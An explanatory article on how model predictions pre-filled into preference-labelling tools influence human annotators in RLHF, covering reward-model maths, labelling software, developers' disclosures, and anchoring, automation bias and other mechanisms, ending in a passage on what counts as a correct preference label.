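# Model-assisted labelling of preference data and the anchoring of human annotators

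## How preference data is labelled and where model predictions enter

Preference data records which of two or more AI responses to the same prompt someone judged better. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train their models on this data and also use it to compare models. The people who judge the responses are called annotators, and each recorded judgement is a preference label. Careful judging is slow, so developers look for ways to speed it up. One way is model-assisted labelling, in which a model predicts the label and an annotator then confirms or changes it.

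Labelbox's *Import LLM response evaluations annotations*, a developer guide from a company that sells labelling software, gives a small example. A customer tells an online shop that a week-old vacuum cleaner has already broken. Response A apologises at length, asks what is wrong with the machine and for the order number, and mentions a possible replacement or refund. Response B, about a third as long, apologises, asks for the order number or receipt, and offers a replacement. Under the heading "Choose the best response", the annotator can choose Response A, Response B or Tie, and there is a box for the reason. The sample code uploads "Response B" as the answer in advance, so the annotator opens the task with B already selected and can submit it or pick something else.

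Such an answer is called a pre-filled label. A blind label is one that an annotator gives before seeing any model prediction for that item, if they see one at all.

The vacuum cleaner case has no single correct answer. Someone who likes brevity will choose B, and someone who wants the shop to keep a refund open will choose A. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a study of how to assess and pay preference annotators, argues that preference data typically has no "true label" because annotators may legitimately prefer different things, and treats this as a basic difference from older labelling work such as image classification. A project manager who wants to know whether B was a good suggestion therefore has little to check it against except other people's judgements.

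### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers collect comparisons because they cannot write down a formula for a good answer. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, the training method that made this kind of data important), Lambert adds that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some projects ask annotators only to choose between answers, while others use a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce even these ratings to a binary signal before training.

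That signal trains a reward model, which gives any response to a prompt a single number, its score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of the two responses. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

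Suppose the reward model gives Response A a score of 0.5 and Response B a score of 1.5. The difference r_A − r_B is −1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.27 that an annotator prefers A and 0.73 that they prefer B. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the choice the annotator records, and adjusts it more when that choice was less expected. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice, which is 0.31 for a label favouring B and 1.31 for a label favouring A. Training pushes the score difference with a strength of one minus that probability, which is 0.27 towards B if the label favours B and 0.73 towards A if it favours A.

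With many labels, the scores settle at values whose predicted probabilities match the observed choices. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer B to A, the best-fitting score difference is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41 in B's favour. The 60–40 split is therefore informative, because it trains the reward model to score B only slightly higher than A.

Once trained, the reward model scores another model's responses in place of the annotators, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A related method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the annotated pairs without a separate reward model. Developers use millions of annotated comparisons in these two ways, according to *How Humans Help LLMs*. Neither method accounts for how the annotator made the choice, so a label that someone weighed for ten minutes is treated the same as a pre-filled label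 that someone left unchanged.

Ten minutes per pair is realistic. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing models that grade other models, 15 annotators compared pairs of responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety and wrote a rationale for each verdict. They averaged 12 minutes per pair and $25 an hour, or about $5 a pair. At that rate, 100,000 pairs would cost $500,000, which is roughly Lambert's example of a smaller contract with a data vendor. Having several people judge each pair multiplies the cost. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, required three to five independent annotators per sample and kept the three annotations that agreed most with each other. A tool that cuts even a few minutes from each judgement can therefore save the buyer a lot of money.

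### The points at which a prediction can enter

The most direct form of help is to put the model's choice in the answer field, as in the vacuum cleaner example. Designers can present the same suggestion more or less forcefully. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared a plain line of suggested tags, the same line marked as coming from an AI, and suggested answers highlighted in colour on the questions themselves. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, shows reviewers a model's candidate label and the relevant claims in the response. Reviewers must select a label from the list of options rather than just approve or reject the candidate. The designers chose this to reduce automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice instead of checking it.

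A model can also suggest a score for each response instead of naming the better one. An annotator who sees a 4 beside one response and a 5 beside the other can still infer the suggested preference. Such scores often come with a written critique, which gives the annotator reasons as well as a number. A good critique may point out a factual error that the annotator would have missed, but a bad one may be just as fluent, and it still directs the annotator's attention to the points it raises.

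Retrieved evidence, such as a search result or a quotation, in principle leaves the annotator to decide what it shows and which response is better. In practice, evidence can be hard to separate from a verdict. The annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) could consult leading LLMs as well as a search engine, and an LLM asked to check a response can easily also produce a verdict on which response is better.

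Finally, a model's predictions can determine which items people see, without appearing on the annotator's screen. Under confidence routing, the project keeps the model's label where the model is confident and sends the remaining items to people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a research paper from Google DeepMind, combines this kind of routing with AI help for the people who label the remaining items, in a task about factual accuracy. A milder version changes only the order of work. Potato's *AI-Assisted Annotation Guide*, which documents an open-source labelling tool, describes a queue that puts the items the model is uncertain about first. An annotator who receives a routed item may well label it without seeing the model's prediction, and that label is then as independent as any other. But under confidence routing, nobody checks the items on which the model was confident, so its mistakes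 on those items go uncaught.

Preventing all of this requires a project to deliberately hide information from annotators. In the human audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators saw the prompt, a reference answer, the criterion and two anonymous responses. The organisers withheld the model names, the training methods, the automatic scores and which response the automatic scorer preferred.

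An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares responses in place of a person. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for generating preference data, the judge receives an instruction, a response and a scoring rubric, and returns an integer from 1 to 5. It scores instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness separately, each with its own rubric. No annotator takes part, and anyone who trains on the scores knows that a model produced them. By contrast, a pre-filled label that an annotator has confirmed goes into the dataset as a human judgement, even if the same kind of judge produced it.

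### What the labelling tools store and display

Pre-filled labels are a standard feature of labelling software. The open-source tool Argilla calls them suggestions. According to Argilla's *Work with suggestions and responses*, which documents an earlier version of the tool, a suggestion holds the question's name, the proposed value, and optionally a confidence score and the name of the model (the "agent"). One example is a preference ranking that puts reply 2 first, reply 1 second and reply 3 last, with scores of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.01. Argilla stores the annotator's own answer separately, as a response.

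The separation mostly disappears on screen. According to Argilla's *Annotate your dataset*, suggestions appear in the form as pre-filled responses, with a small sparkle icon and, if the project's administrator supplied one, a confidence score. Administrators can also keep suggested labels at the top of the list of options. An annotator who agrees clicks Submit or presses Enter, which records the suggestions as that annotator's response and brings up the next record. Agreeing with the model therefore takes one keystroke, while disagreeing takes at least two and requires some idea of the better answer.

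The same guide recommends the view that shows one record at a time, to avoid "potential biases introduced by using filters, search, sorting and bulk labeling". It doesn't mention suggestions as a source of bias, although the recommended view shows the model's answer on every record, while the alternative, which lists many records on a page, hides nearly all suggestions. An older guide, Argilla's *Annotate a dataset*, goes further and proposes using the list view to submit records in bulk when their suggestion score is above a "safe threshold". Annotators who do this are approving a threshold and hardly judging the individual records.

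Argilla's makers also develop distilabel, a library for generating data with models. One of its components sends annotators a set of responses, with a model's 1-to-5 ratings and written rationales as suggestions. In the published source code, each suggestion includes only the question's name and the proposed value, although the format also allows a confidence score and the model's name. Someone who examines such a dataset later could compare the suggestions with the annotators' answers but would have to look elsewhere to find out which model made the suggestions.

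Label Studio, another widely used tool, stores the model's output in a list called "predictions", with a model version, an optional score and the proposed result. One task can hold predictions from several models. These entries are read-only. If a project is set to show predictions to annotators, the software copies the prediction into each new annotation, and the annotator edits the copy. If the setting is off, annotators label blind, and the predictions stay on file for comparison. Another option reveals predictions only when the annotator takes some action to see them. A troubleshooting article by HumanSignal, the company behind Label Studio, advises turning this option off if annotators cannot see the predictions.

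In Labelbox, one parameter determines whether data is imported as pre-labels or as finished labels. A developer prepares the same block of data in either case, then passes it as "predictions" to create pre-labels or as "labels" to import finished answers. A pre-label becomes what Labelbox calls a "ground truth" annotation once a person has reviewed and submitted the item. Ground truth usually means the set of labels treated as correct when scoring other labels or models. The software can record that a person submitted the item, but anyone using the label has to trust that the person reviewed it.

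The makers promote these features for their speed. Argilla describes suggestions as a way to make annotation faster. Labelbox describes a shift from creating annotations by hand to a faster routine of reviewing, correcting and confirming them, and elsewhere promises more accurate labels as well. They give no measurements with these claims, which are mostly about labelling in general, such as outlining objects in photographs, marking names in a text or assigning categories to a document. Correcting a nearly right outline is plainly less work than drawing one. The saving is less obvious when the task is to choose between two responses, because clicking a button takes very little time. Nearly all of the 12 minutes in the *PRIMEAPE* project must have gone into reading, thinking and writing the rationale, so a pre-filled choice can save much time only if annotators do less of those things.

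### What the laboratories disclose

The largest developers do not disclose how often they show model predictions to their preference annotators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they reveal about their flagship models. The average was about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the most opaque topics. One indicator covers the instructions a developer gives to the people who generate its data, which would naturally include any rule about model suggestions.

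Anthropic, the developer of Claude, received no point for that indicator. In its *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the same index, Stanford CRFM acknowledges that the company published detailed instructions in its earlier research on human feedback, but could not establish that they are still in use. Later documents are no more specific. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a short section on crowd workers lists "preference selection" among their tasks and otherwise deals with pay and working conditions. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the same model, mentions "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" and, under a separate heading, synthetic data from language models, but does not explain who or what produced the preferences. An Anthropic privacy notice comes closest to describing the work. It states that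 the model generates several responses to a prompt and human reviewers evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, but it does not describe what else the reviewers see on screen.

OpenAI and Google give less detail. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI (2026) lists "human trainers" and researchers among the sources of its training data, and it repeated the phrase for GPT-5.6. For Gemini, Google (2026) lists "human-preference data" as one ingredient of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* uses the same words. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google scored zero even on the first and most general question, about which methods it uses to acquire data. None of these passages mentions whether the companies use pre-filled labels, critiques or routing.

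Smaller and more open projects disclose more. The Skywork team named the LLMs that its annotators could consult, and NVIDIA named the two vendors that managed the annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Such disclosures are still exceptions. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it, and that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. Google DeepMind has closely studied ways to help human raters, but it would be a guess to infer that Gemini's preference labels were produced with such help. With so little disclosed, pre-filled labels could be widely used or not used at all.

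### The information in a confirmed label

The damage done when annotators copy a model's prediction depends on why the developer asked for human labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to more cases than the designers could handle themselves, supply independent evidence about some fact, or have a degree of authority to decide how a model should behave, as representatives of the wider population. Designers who only want their own standards applied, and who have good reason to think the model applies them, lose little when annotators leave its labels unchanged. If the labels are supposed to be evidence, a copied label counts the model's prediction twice, the second time as a person's independent judgement. If the annotators are there to exercise authority, copying means that the model's decision is recorded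 as the public's.

In the vacuum cleaner task, an annotator who changes B to A has clearly added information, because the new answer did not come from the suggestion. But annotators will keep most of a good model's suggestions, and those labels are harder to interpret. One annotator might read both responses, prefer the shorter one and submit B. Another might skim the first line, see that B is selected and press Enter. The dataset records the same human preference for B in both cases, so it is unclear what a confirmed label adds to the model's prediction.

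## Anchoring, automation bias, saved effort and justified trust

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Response A is long and has numbered steps. Response B is short and includes a warning that hot water will shrink the wool. A labelling tool has pre-filled "A". Four annotators all submit A, though each would have chosen B without seeing the pre-filled label.

Ines reads both responses carefully. Because the tool has already selected A, she starts by asking whether A is better, notices how clear its steps are, and gives the warning in B less weight than she otherwise would. By the time she submits, she believes A is better. Tom assumes that the model has already compared the two, so he reads A, skims B and misses the warning. Ruth reads both and slightly prefers B, but choosing B opens a box asking her to explain the change, and she doesn't think the pair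 is worth the trouble. Karim also leans towards B, but he knows that the model is right more often than he is on pairs where he hesitates, so he goes with the model.

Ines's label is a case of anchoring, in which a value seen first influences a later judgement more than its weight as evidence justifies. Tom shows automation bias, because he follows a machine's advice instead of checking. Ruth saves effort by leaving a pre-filled label in place, since changing it doesn't seem worth the work. Karim has justified trust in the model, since he moves towards its prediction as far as its known reliability warrants. He is the only one of the four who has reasoned correctly from what he knew, but his label is no better evidence than theirs of what he would have chosen alone.

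### A number from a wheel of fortune

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, gave the classic demonstration of anchoring. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then estimated it by moving up or down from there. The median estimate was 25 for groups that started from 10 and 45 for groups that started from 65. A 55-point difference between arbitrary starting numbers therefore produced a 20-point difference between estimates, about 36% as large. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

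Everyone could see that the number came from a wheel, so nobody had reason to learn anything from it, which rules out justified trust. There was no expert machine to defer to, which rules out automation bias. Saved effort is ruled out too, because writing down 45 takes no less effort than writing down 25.

Tversky and Kahneman explain anchoring by proposing that people start from the value they have and adjust it, but stop too soon. To support this, they gave one group of high school students five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1, and gave another group the same numbers in ascending order. The students had time to multiply only the first few numbers and then had to extrapolate. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one, which starts with smaller numbers. Both were far below the correct answer, 40,320.

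The main rival explanation is selective search, which the psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler developed in the 1990s. To decide whether the African share is above or below 65%, a person considers whether it could be 65% and recalls facts that would fit, such as how many countries Africa has. Those facts are still fresh in memory when the person makes the estimate. This account does little to explain the multiplication problem, where there are no supporting facts to recall. Both processes may well occur.

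The difference matters for preference labels. An annotator who sees a suggested score of 5 can stop adjusting at 4 when 3 would have been right, but a choice between A and B has no values in between, so stopping too soon doesn't describe Ines's case well. Selective search fits it better, because the pre-filled "A" led her to look for the merits of A. If anchoring works this way in such tasks, asking annotators to read more carefully may not help much, since they can read carefully and still look mainly for the merits of the suggested answer.

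Anchoring also occurs in annotation work without any AI. In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, Toker, Sarne and Schler had people score food and hotel reviews from 1 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive), one at a time and without returning to earlier ones. Some versions began with the most negative or the most positive reviews. Across 17 experiments with 1,640 annotators, the opening reviews biased later scores, and a well-chosen opening set of three reduced the error. These annotators saw earlier items, not a proposed answer to the current one, so the study is only loosely comparable to work with pre-filled labels. A closer parallel is Schultze's 2010 German dissertation on the overuse of invalid advice, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, in which people failed to discount advice fully even when it was useless.

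A good model's suggestions are useful, though, so it is easy to mistake justified trust for anchoring. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins compares anchoring to pricing a four-bedroom house by starting from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door, which is sensible if the buyer then adjusts for the extra bedroom. Moving towards a reliable model's choice may be equally sensible. Only movement beyond what the model's reliability justifies counts as anchoring, so measuring it requires some idea of how reliable the model is.

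### Following the machine in the cockpit

Research on automation bias began with pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues use the term for errors people make when automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The term is now often used more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it as the tendency to rely too much on AI systems. That definition would cover Ines and perhaps Ruth as well as Tom, so the narrower one is more useful for distinguishing their cases.

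The aviation researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine failed to report it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. Both can happen in preference labelling. Tom's error is one of commission. An annotator makes an error of omission if a model's critique lists the faults of Response B but leaves out an invented reference in Response A, and the annotator never notices it.

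*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students in a basic flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

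Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the map or the gauges contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, so an exaggerated opinion of it does not explain their errors. The aid still improved overall performance, from an average of 83.68 correct responses out of 100 to 88.67, so someone who looked only at the totals would have judged it a success.

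The students might have looked at the gauges and disbelieved them, or they might not have looked. To find out, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show the other engine failing. Each student made 18 choices, and the stated reliability of each source varied between choices. With both sources in front of them, students mostly followed the more reliable one, and on average they did not favour the computer. A similar scenario about a car, with 69 students, gave the same average result. Skitka concludes that the students in the simulator had failed to check the gauges. This evidence is indirect, since the written scenario had no joystick task or time pressure, but it suggests that Tom would have taken the warning in B seriously if he had read it.

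In another simulator experiment with 144 students, neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside every instruction reduced either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify instructions had no reliable effect. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce errors of omission. Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted in a companion study of two-person crews of professional pilots.

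It is unclear how far this carries over to labelling. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as the joystick did in the simulator. An annotator usually judges one pair at a time and can take longer over it, which may make complacency less likely. But checking a suggested preference takes longer than glancing at a gauge. It can mean rereading two long responses and looking up a fact, and the annotator has no instrument that is always right to check against.

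### The price of changing an answer

Ruth need not believe anything about the model to behave as she does. Her pre-filled label is a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, and people keep defaults more often than they would choose the same option on an empty form. For example, employers who automatically enrol new staff in a pension plan get more members than employers who ask staff to sign up, even if leaving the plan is easy.

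In labelling software, departing from the default usually takes little extra effort, such as the extra keystroke in Argilla. It takes more if the tool asks for a reason whenever an annotator changes the suggestion. At the $25 an hour that the *PRIMEAPE* annotators earned, a two-minute explanation costs 83 cents. Ruth's employer bears that cost if it pays by the hour, but Ruth bears it if she is paid per pair. She will then change the label only if recording her real preference is worth more to her than the lost time. Annotators are more likely to make the effort when their preference is strong, so saved effort should distort the labels on close pairs most.

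Survey respondents learn which answers bring follow-up questions and begin to avoid them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) expected annotators to avoid corrections in the same way if each one meant extra work, and tested this in an experiment with 2,784 participants.

An annotator can also save effort earlier, by not reading the responses at all. To an observer this looks like automation bias, and the two probably often occur together, but the reasons differ. Tom skims because he trusts the model's label, while a tired annotator might accept a pre-filled label even if it had been chosen by a coin toss.

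### How far a good prediction should move an annotator

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far Karim should move. Suppose he is 60% sure that B is better, and he knows that the model chooses the better response 80% of the time. "Better" could mean, for instance, the response that most annotators prefer when they label blind. The model chooses A. The probability that A is better is then

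P(A better, given that the model chose A) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32/0.44 ≈ 0.73.

Of 100 such pairs, A would be better in 40, and the model would choose A in 32 of those. B would be better in the other 60, and the model would wrongly choose A in 12 of those. The model would therefore choose A 44 times and be right 32 times, so Karim should go from 40% sure of A to 73% sure, and submit A. If he had started out 90% sure of B, the same calculation would make him only 31% sure of A, and he should change the label to B. With two options, an annotator who disagrees with the model should switch to its choice when its reliability is higher than their own confidence.

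The result also makes anchoring measurable. An annotator who starts where Karim did and ends up 85% sure of A has moved 12 points too far, while one who ends up at 50% has relied too little on the model.

This calculation assumes that Karim's impression and the model's choice are independent given which response is better. The model must be right 80% of the time both on pairs where he leans the right way and on pairs where he leans the wrong way. It must also be right 80% of the time on pairs where he is this unsure, which is doubtful if he is unsure because the two responses are nearly equal in quality. If the model is right on only 60% of such pairs, the probability that its choice is better is exactly 50%, and Karim has no reason to switch.

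Shared tastes cause a different problem when Karim and the model agree. If Karim leans 60% towards A and the model also chooses A, the formula raises his confidence to 86%. But if both simply favour long responses, so that the model chooses A whenever Karim leans that way, its choice gives him no new information and he should stay at 60%. Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?*, note that advice from sources with dependent errors is usually less accurate but shows more consensus. A model trained on labels from people like Karim has probably picked up some of their tastes.

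Even when the assumption holds, correct reasoning by each annotator can spoil the dataset. If 100 annotators each start out 60% sure of B and don't see the model's choice, they will all vote for B. If they see that the model chose A, each becomes 73% sure of A and votes for A. Each vote is then a well-founded best guess, but all 100 votes repeat the model's single choice.

### People checking other people's work

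Statistical offices ran into the same difficulty long before language models. Census respondents describe their occupation or industry in their own words, and coders assign each answer a number from an official list. Offices traditionally had a second person check the codes. In dependent verification, the checker reviews the first coder's code for mistakes, much as an annotator reviews a pre-filled label. In independent verification, the checker codes the answer without seeing the first code, as in blind labelling.

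Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, describes an evaluation of dependent verification in the 1965 Swedish census. Three especially skilled coders independently recoded samples. The code that at least two of them chose counted as correct, and an expert decided the cases where all three differed. On an easy item, relationship to the head of the household, the first coders made 19 errors in 1,147 cases, and the checkers removed 53% of them, leaving 9. On a hard item, industry, which had a three-digit code, the first coders made 80 errors in 548 cases, and the checkers removed 34%, leaving 53. Lyberg warns that the method may make the checkers look worse than they were, because the skilled coders themselves disagreed on about 14% of the industry cases. Still, by 1986 Statistics Sweden had largely changed to independent verification, although it was slower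 and more expensive.

Later experiments pointed the same way. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, report that checkers of codes missed at least half of the errors. In a related task, where people went over an existing list of housing units and added any that were missing, they added only 81% of them. The 2012 work explains such failures with four principles from social psychology, which Beck and colleagues restate for AI suggestions:

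1. People try to keep their mental effort low, so they may accept a suggestion without evaluating it properly.
2. They rely on rules of thumb and don't weigh each case on its own.
3. Liking, familiarity or an impression of competence can overrule their reasoning.
4. They expect a system to follow some logic, so even a wrong suggestion can look as if there were a reason behind it.

The first principle describes Ruth, and the third and fourth together come close to describing Tom. But the census checkers were reviewing codes that other people had assigned, so automation bias, in the sense of deference to a machine, cannot explain why they let half or more of the errors through. Anchoring, saved effort and misplaced trust in a colleague can. Removing the word "AI" from a pre-filled label may therefore leave much of the problem in place.

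### Annotators who distrust the model

Some annotators make the opposite mistake. A fifth annotator, Lena, doubts that a machine can judge writing, so she changes a pre-filled "A" to B on a pair where she would have chosen A blind. If A was right, her change is an over-correction. Psychologists call her attitude algorithm aversion. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people grew more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperformed humans overall. They also cite evidence that people rely on a system more, and make more errors, if they see its strengths before its weaknesses. The first few suggestions an annotator sees could therefore make them rely on the model more or less.

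People underuse advice from other people as well as from machines. According to Schultze, the most stable finding in research on advice is that people give too much weight to their own judgement and too little to their adviser's. This is compatible with the finding that people cannot fully ignore useless advice. Someone who moved a third of the way towards every suggestion, whatever its quality, would underuse good advice and overuse bad advice.

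Trust and distrust can also cancel out in an average. Skitka scored each choice in the engine scenario as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The students' individual averages clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, and a student at either value had followed one source in 12 of the 18 choices and the other in 6. The overall mean, however, was almost neutral, at 0.01. Similarly, a labelling project's annotators could accept about the right number of suggestions on average while some accept too many and others too few. This is one reason Beck and colleagues measured attitudes to AI before their experiment.

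### Telling the mechanisms apart

Accepted labels look the same whichever mechanism produced them, so a project can separate the mechanisms only by changing the task and seeing whether acceptance changes. If a tool fills in A or B at random and annotators know this, their answers should match the pre-filled label half the time. Any agreement beyond that cannot be justified trust and is most likely anchoring or saved effort. If accepting and rejecting also take equal effort, saved effort is ruled out and anchoring remains. Hiding that a suggestion comes from an AI removes the reason to defer to a machine, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* made roughly this comparison by showing suggestions with and without an AI label.

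When annotators answer before seeing the model's prediction, none of the mechanisms can affect that first answer. They can affect only a later revision, where anchoring and saved effort favour the annotator's own answer because it is already in place. The table's least certain entry is for automation bias with random predictions. This bias should mostly disappear once people know that the machine is guessing, but the students in the simulator followed an aid even though they knew it was fallible and underestimated its reliability.

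| Mechanism | Annotators know the prediction is random | Annotators do not know it comes from an AI | Accepting and rejecting take equal effort | Annotators answer first and may then revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Remains | Remains | Remains | Pulls towards the annotator's own answer |
| Automation bias | Mostly disappears | Disappears, unless annotators guess the source | Remains | Some annotators switch to the model's choice without checking |
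| Saved effort | Remains | Remains | Disappears | Favours keeping the annotator's own answer |
| Justified trust | Disappears | Shrinks, because annotators cannot judge the reliability | Remains | Remains; annotators revise when the model is more reliable than they are |
| Distrust of algorithms | Hard to detect, because ignoring the prediction is now correct | Disappears, unless annotators guess the source | Remains, and rejections may rise | Favours keeping the annotator's own answer |

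## What a wrong label means when the subject is a preference

It is tempting to call all four labels on the wool jumper wrong, even Karim's, because each annotator would have chosen B blind. The argument behind that verdict has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Pre-filling changes the labels that annotators give.
2. The label an annotator would have given blind is the right standard.
3. Therefore, pre-filling biases the labels.

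Experiments can test the first premise but not the second, because an experiment only measures how far labels move from a standard that someone has already chosen. Preference data has at least four possible standards, and the same label can be correct under one and wrong under another.

### One pair and four standards

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why leap years exist. Response A explains in four lively paragraphs that the calendar would otherwise drift against the seasons, but it wrongly says that every fourth year is a leap year, including 1900. Response B gives the same explanation in two flat sentences and correctly says that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 1900 was not one. Without a suggested label, Noor, an annotator, would choose A because she enjoys the explanation and doesn't notice the error about 1900. But the labelling tool has pre-filled B,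 and she submits that instead.

If the standard is **her first blind judgement**, her label is wrong. This standard is practical because a project can obtain it just by hiding the prediction. But first judgements are not very stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, had ten participants judge 75 pairs of responses to their own questions, then judge the same pairs again three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of cases, rising to 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and falling to 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Ten people can give only a rough estimate, but if it is about right, roughly a third of Noor's labels could change between a blind session and an assisted one even if the pre-filled labels had no effect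 on her.

A blind label also depends on how the project asks for it. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students score responses one at a time and, on another occasion, choose between the same responses in pairs. The preference implied by a student's scores matched that student's choice only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one of the two formats, and reversals made up 12% of cases. The students saw no model prediction in either format, so Noor's blind choice may also depend on which format the project uses.

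Annotators who label blind also have leanings. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), people tend to prefer responses that validate the user, by a margin of 10.6% in Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, 8.6% in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses, and 1.5% in a third dataset. Some of this preference is justified, because users are often right.

A second standard is **the judgement she would reach with time and information**. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes the preferences a person's behaviour reveals from informed preferences, which are what the person would want if rational and informed. Noor would look up 1900 and switch to B, because she would hate to teach her pupils a false date. By this standard the assisted label is right, and the tool only helped her reach it sooner. Another reader who only wanted to understand the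 drift might still prefer A after learning of the error.

Nobody can observe an informed preference directly, but a project can get closer to it by giving annotators more time, a search engine or a critique that points out the wrong date. More time won't help if the question is unclear. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes between judging something to be good of its kind and preferring it all things considered. For example, Noor could think B is the better reference entry and still prefer to read A.

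The third standard is **an expert's verdict or a checkable answer**. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue against aligning AI to aggregated human preferences. They argue that people say they want accuracy but reward the answer that feels right to them. They would measure accuracy against outside benchmarks rather than by annotators' approval. A calendar shows that A is wrong about 1900, so B is the right label for accuracy.

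*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) shows how far apart unaided annotators and experts can be. In the study, GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in about 50 or 100 words, with or without deliberate errors. Crowd workers and a better-qualified group of annotators, the experts, then compared the answers in pairs. The paper reports the results as Elo ratings, where a higher rating means more wins. Crowd workers rated long answers with several major errors at 1025 and short correct ones at 970, so the flawed answers would win about 58% of direct comparisons. The experts rated them at 892 and 1029, so the flawed answers would win about 31%. When GPT-4 judged the same answers, it also rated the short correct ones higher, so pre-filling its choices would probably have improved the crowd's labels on these pairs.

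Noor's pair is harder, because one wrong date is only a minor error. Wu and Aji's experts preferred long answers with one minor error to short correct ones, by 1137 to 1029. They may have missed some of the errors, or noticed them and valued the extra detail more. Annotators can look up whether 1900 was a leap year, but not how much a wrong date should count against a better explanation. Kazeev and Phan would settle that with a rule that other merits cannot outweigh accuracy, and would leave matters such as tone to people's preferences.

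Later work also counts against unaided judgement on factual questions. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged dense answers with many references to be good, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team reports lower agreement rates for people working without LLM tools than for LLMs combined with human curation. The rates were 81% against 87% on one set of tasks and 76% against 77% on another, and the team notes that the combination's advantage was greatest on objective tasks.

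The last candidate is **the spread of views in a population**. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) treat disagreement as information about how people see harm. In *PluriHarms*, they asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100, and found that disagreement depended partly on who the annotators were. For instance, people with more experience of toxic behaviour online tended to give higher ratings.

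Suppose 60 of 100 people would choose A for the leap-year question and 40 would choose B. Noor's label is then neither right nor wrong, since many people would have given it unaided. But if pre-filling B raises the number who choose it from 40 to 70, the labels as a whole misrepresent the population's preferences, and nobody could discover this by inspecting labels one at a time.

| Standard | What it favours in the leap-year pair | Noor's assisted label, B |
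|---|---|---|
| First blind judgement | A | Wrong |
| Judgement with time and information | B for Noor, perhaps A for someone else | Right |
| Expert or checkable answer | B on accuracy; experts may still prefer A overall | Right, if accuracy decides |
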